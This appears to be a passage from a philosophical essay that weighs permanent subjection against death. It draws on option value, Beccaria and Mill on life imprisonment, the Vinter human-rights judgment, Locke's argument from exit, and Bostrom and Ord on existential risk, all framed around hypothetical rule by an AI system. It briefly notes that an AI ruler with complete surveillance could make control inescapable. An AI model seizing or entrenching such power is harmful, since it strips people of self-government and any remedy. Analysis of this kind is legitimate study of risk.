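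The same reasoning applies to handing over power. Suppose a city is considering letting an AI system govern it. Compared with a value of 1 for each year in which the residents govern themselves, there is a 70% chance that each year under the system will be worth 1.2 and a 30% chance that it will be worth 0.7. For a 30-year-old resident, an irrevocable handover is worth 52.5 units on average, slightly more than the 50 she would get under self-government. If the residents could cancel the arrangement after five years, it would be worth 56.6, because they would keep the system only if it governed well. Irrevocability therefore lowers the value of the handover to her by about 4 units. Even if any handover had to be final, it would be better for her if the city first waited five years while another city tried the system, an option worth 56.3 units.

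She can object that officials took an irrevocable step when they could have waited, even if the step looked favourable on average. But option value disappears if there is nothing left to learn. If everyone already knows how the ruler will behave, the only loss is the years themselves. The OECD warns against adding option value as a separate benefit, because a proper comparison of the possible sequences of decisions already includes it. The 4 units consist entirely of years in which the city would have dismissed a bad ruler.

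Option value is also a reason to rank death as worse, because death closes off every later choice. People who believe that a regime is permanent may be wrong, and they can discover this only if they stay alive. Suppose the woman living at −0.2 thinks the ruler probably can't fall. If there is more than about a 44% chance that he actually has a 2% chance of falling each year, her future is worth living on average.

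### Life imprisonment compared with execution

Life imprisonment without prospect of release is the closest thing in ordinary law to permanent subjection, and people have compared it with execution for centuries. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), which inspired much of the movement against the death penalty, Beccaria proposed replacing execution with "perpetual slavery". He thought the daily warning of a convict at hard labour would deter criminals better than a brief execution, because lasting impressions affect people more than momentary ones.

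Critics objected that Beccaria's alternative was just as cruel as death. He replied that if all the miserable moments of a slave's life came at once, they would be worse than any other punishment, but they are spread over many years. He added that the punishment is "more terrible to the spectator than to the sufferer himself", because the spectator adds up all the misery. The convict, he wrote, is too occupied with the present to think about the future and finds consolations that outsiders don't know about.

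This is a good reason to distrust outsiders' horror, and it resembles what later researchers found about illness. But we still have reason to add up the years, because a convict's bad days, unlike delays spread across many train passengers, all happen to one person, even if he never thinks about them all together.

In his 1868 *Speech In Favor of Capital Punishment* to the British Parliament, Mill agreed with Beccaria that appearances mislead, but thought they do so in the opposite direction. He believed that execution seems more severe than it is, while life at hard labour seems less severe. He contrasted "the short pang of a rapid death" with a "living tomb" of monotonous work, without pleasant sights or sounds and with nothing to hope for but a slightly better diet. He therefore defended hanging for the worst murders as the less cruel punishment.

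Mill's comparison is almost entirely about suffering. He said the law only hastens a death that would have come anyway, and he gave no weight to the years a hanged man loses. That is reasonable only if those years would have been worth nothing or less, as he evidently believed. The prisoner he described also lacks so much besides hope that we can't tell from his example how much of the cruelty comes from hopelessness. Mill acknowledged that condemned people thankfully accept life imprisonment instead of death, but he attributed this to death's power over the imagination.

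Condemned prisoners disagree about whether life without parole is better than death. For The Marshall Project's *We Asked Ohio’s Death Row What They Think* (2026), 16 of them responded to the governor's call to abolish the death penalty. Several had hoped he would change their sentences to life without parole, and some dreamed of taking college courses or mentoring younger prisoners. A couple said life without parole would be worse than death. One of them, Thomas Knuff, didn't want his sentence changed and said that "life in prison is no life I want".

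People serving life without parole can sound just as bleak. The criminologist Margaret Leigey interviewed 25 men who had been in prison for at least 20 years with virtually no chance of release. They called their sentence "the hard death penalty", and some wished they had been sentenced to death instead. A prisoner quoted in Human Rights Watch's *I Just Want to Give Back* (2023) thought it worse than being on death row, because people inside slowly deteriorate in mind or body. In *Life Without Parole, America's Other Death Penalty*, Johnson and McGunigall-Smith (2008) drew on interviews with seven condemned men and 22 prisoners serving life without parole in Utah, and judged the two groups' suffering comparable, though different in kind.

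These groups are small, and the researchers did not choose them at random. Both sides of the argument about life without parole also have reason to stress how harsh it is. Johnson and McGunigall-Smith recommend the sentence as a severe enough replacement for execution, while Human Rights Watch reports on the damage it does.

A bigger problem is that few American prisoners are choosing between dying and living. A condemned prisoner typically waits for decades, and Ohio has not executed anyone under its present governor. A death sentence may also bring legal help. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Many death row inmates oppose bid to halt executions* (2012), many condemned Californians opposed replacing the death penalty because they would have lost their state-paid lawyers. They preferred a small risk of execution, with a better chance of overturning their convictions, to a life sentence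 without that help. This doesn't mean that they would rather die than stay in prison.

About one in ten people executed in the United States since 1977 had given up their appeals. That is stronger evidence than a remark to a journalist, because they did die. But many of them were mentally ill, and most had already spent years on death row, where one Ohio prisoner calls the conditions "soul-murdering". The rest continued their appeals, though some hoped for release and not just a longer life in prison.

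The two punishments differ more clearly in what can be put right. Mill admitted that nobody can correct the mistake of hanging an innocent man, and he thought this would be a decisive objection in countries with unreliable courts. Johnson and McGunigall-Smith point out that a life sentence leaves far more time for evidence of innocence to emerge, and for the state to release and perhaps compensate the prisoner. Permanent disempowerment rules out release by definition, but not every remedy. The ruler could still give the woman on the maintenance crew shorter hours or let her see her son more often. Nobody can do such things for someone who has died, so the loss of remedy counts more heavily against death than against subjection.

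### Hope and the Vinter judgment

The most developed argument that hope matters in its own right comes from human rights law. In *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), three men serving "whole life orders" for murder in England complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Under the published policy, a minister would release such prisoners only if they were terminally ill or physically incapacitated. The Court's Grand Chamber held, by 16 votes to one, that this violated the ban on inhuman or degrading punishment. It ruled that a life sentence must include a review that can lead to release, and found strong international support for holding one within 25 years.

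The judges reasoned that the grounds for detaining someone, such as punishment and public safety, can change over time, and that only a review can show whether they still apply. Without one, they said, a prisoner can never atone, and his punishment grows the longer he lives. They also followed Germany's Constitutional Court in holding that a state violates human dignity if it takes away a person's freedom without giving him at least a chance to regain it. In a separate opinion, Judge Ann Power-Forde called this "the right to hope".

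The judgment distinguishes the prospect of release from the number of years in prison. A prisoner who gets regular reviews but dies in prison because he is still dangerous has no complaint on this ground, while a prisoner without reviews has one from the day he is sentenced, even if he would have served just as long. This supports the second of the two women who each lived 50 years at −0.2, since she can object to never having had a chance as well as to the years themselves.

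Only some of the reasoning carries over to her. She has no crime to atone for, and her ruler never had legitimate grounds for detaining her. But the argument from dignity carries over, and if it applies to murderers, it should apply at least as strongly to her.

It is less clear how large this extra complaint is. One of the three men claimed £1,500 for distress, and the Court awarded him nothing, saying that its finding in his favour was sufficient. Courts may have many reasons for not compensating murderers, but the decision gives little sign that the judges thought he had suffered something comparable to death. In an earlier English case, Lord Justice Laws had likened life imprisonment with no possibility of release to the death penalty. In the House of Lords, four of the five judges doubted his reasoning, though mainly the part about retribution.

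Later decisions clarified what counts as a prospect of release. In *Murray v. the Netherlands* (2016), the Grand Chamber found a violation even though the prisoner could ask for a pardon, because he had never received the psychiatric treatment he needed to have a realistic chance of getting one. In *Hutchinson v. the United Kingdom* (2017), it accepted whole life orders by 14 votes to three, after the English Court of Appeal had explained that ministers must release a prisoner whose detention is no longer justified. A remote chance can therefore be enough if it is real. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Graham v. Florida* (2010) that states may not sentence juveniles to life without parole for crimes other than homicide, partly because the sentence denies them hope, though it still ranked that sentence as less severe than death.

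A false hope can comfort people as well as a real one, but it doesn't seem to be worth as much. Suppose a ruler holds a lottery for freedom every year and secretly makes sure that nobody wins. His subjects may be more cheerful than they would be without it, but most people would think he had wronged them further. The European judges likewise require a chance that exists in practice, not just a belief in one.

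The effect of hope on happiness is uncertain. Time reports a study of 45 patients with new colostomies, operations that divert the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Its findings suggest that people may be happier if they stop expecting things to improve, because those who think a hardship is temporary put off adapting to it. An account of the same research, reposted by Bownds (2008), adds that prisoners serving life sentences adapt less well if they have a chance of parole. By contrast, one patient interviewed for *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients* said that knowing the condition would end in a month or two made it bearable, though others who could have had it reversed preferred to stay as they were.

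The quality of a person's years already includes any effect hope has on how she feels. If despair lowers each year from 0.4 to 0.2, her loss over 50 years rises from 30 units to 40, and we shouldn't subtract anything more for despair. The complaint about dignity remains, because it doesn't depend on feelings. It would have to be worth 20 units, or 20 good years of life, to make permanent servitude at 0.4 as great a loss as death. The case law gives no reason to think it is worth nearly that much.

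### The argument from exit

There may be a limit to how bad subjection can be if the subjected person can always choose to die. In *The Second Treatise of Government*, Locke discusses a man who has forfeited his life by committing a crime that deserves death. His captor puts him to work instead of killing him. Locke says this does the man no injury, because if he finds that the hardship of slavery outweighs the value of his life, he can resist his master and so bring about his own death.

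In the loss formula, if death is always available, the years of subjection can't be worth less than zero to a person, because she would not have to live through them. Her loss is then at most the 50 units she would lose by dying. Even permanent torment at −0.2 would be only as bad as death.

The limit depends on the ruler. Locke's master kills slaves who resist, but a ruler who wants his captives alive can respond differently. The captive in the cell can't escape through death because his captors watch him too closely, so he loses the full 60 units at −0.2 and 100 at −1. Earlier tyrants could seldom watch everyone this closely, but a ruler with complete surveillance might. This is probably the most important way permanent control by advanced AI could be worse than past tyrannies.

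The argument is also unreliable where captors are less watchful, because it assumes that people know what their remaining years will be worth and can act on that knowledge calmly. Enslaved people had many other reasons to go on living, including faith, fear and children who needed them. A person in despair may also be badly wrong about what lies ahead, as newly paralysed patients often are. Locke could not have recommended choosing death to anyone else, since he held that human beings belong to God and have no right to destroy themselves.

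Even where the limit holds, the person still has a complaint. Suppose a factory poisons a village's only well, and its owner points out that anyone may move away. The villagers must either drink bad water or lose their homes, and the owner has wronged them whichever they choose. Their complaint is at least as serious as if he had forced the less bad option on them. For someone in torment, the less bad option is death, so her complaint is at least as serious as that of a person facing death. Locke could say that the master does his slave no injury only because the slave had already forfeited his life, and an innocent person has not.

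For the milder grades of disempowerment, emigration is a more relevant way out than death. The schoolteacher and the man by the coast have lives well worth living, but they might prefer to live them elsewhere. People under most historical tyrannies could hope to reach another country. A ruler who controlled the whole world would remove that possibility, and people could then become free only by waiting for him to fall.

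### Humanity's potential and one person's life

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have done the most to make permanence central to writing about existential risk, but they are concerned with what humanity might lose. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers any outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but can't escape a bad form. Some of these dystopias are ones their inhabitants want.

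This kind of permanence is very different from permanence for one person. A ruler with a 2% chance of falling each year will almost certainly be gone within a few centuries, and humanity might then recover completely. Bostrom and Ord would probably not count his rule as an existential catastrophe. Yet a 30-year-old has a 36% chance of never seeing it end, and an 80-year-old with ten years left has an 82% chance. If each year of subjection is worth −0.2, the 80-year-old's future is worth about −0.8 units, so the regime is slightly worse than death for her even though it can be removed. If a regime lasts for someone's whole life, another thousand years of it after her death makes no difference to her welfare.

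Most of the potential that Bostrom and Ord want to protect would be realised in the lives of people who don't yet exist, and a living person can't add their losses to her own claim. She may still have a personal stake in what happens after her death. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do would seem pointless to them if they knew that humanity would die out soon after they did. Someone who has spent her life campaigning for self-government might likewise find her work pointless under a ruler who could never lose power, whereas a cancer researcher might be content for an AI system to finish her work. The campaigner's loss can strengthen her claim because her own life now means less to her, and the size of that loss depends on how much of her life she had given to the cause.
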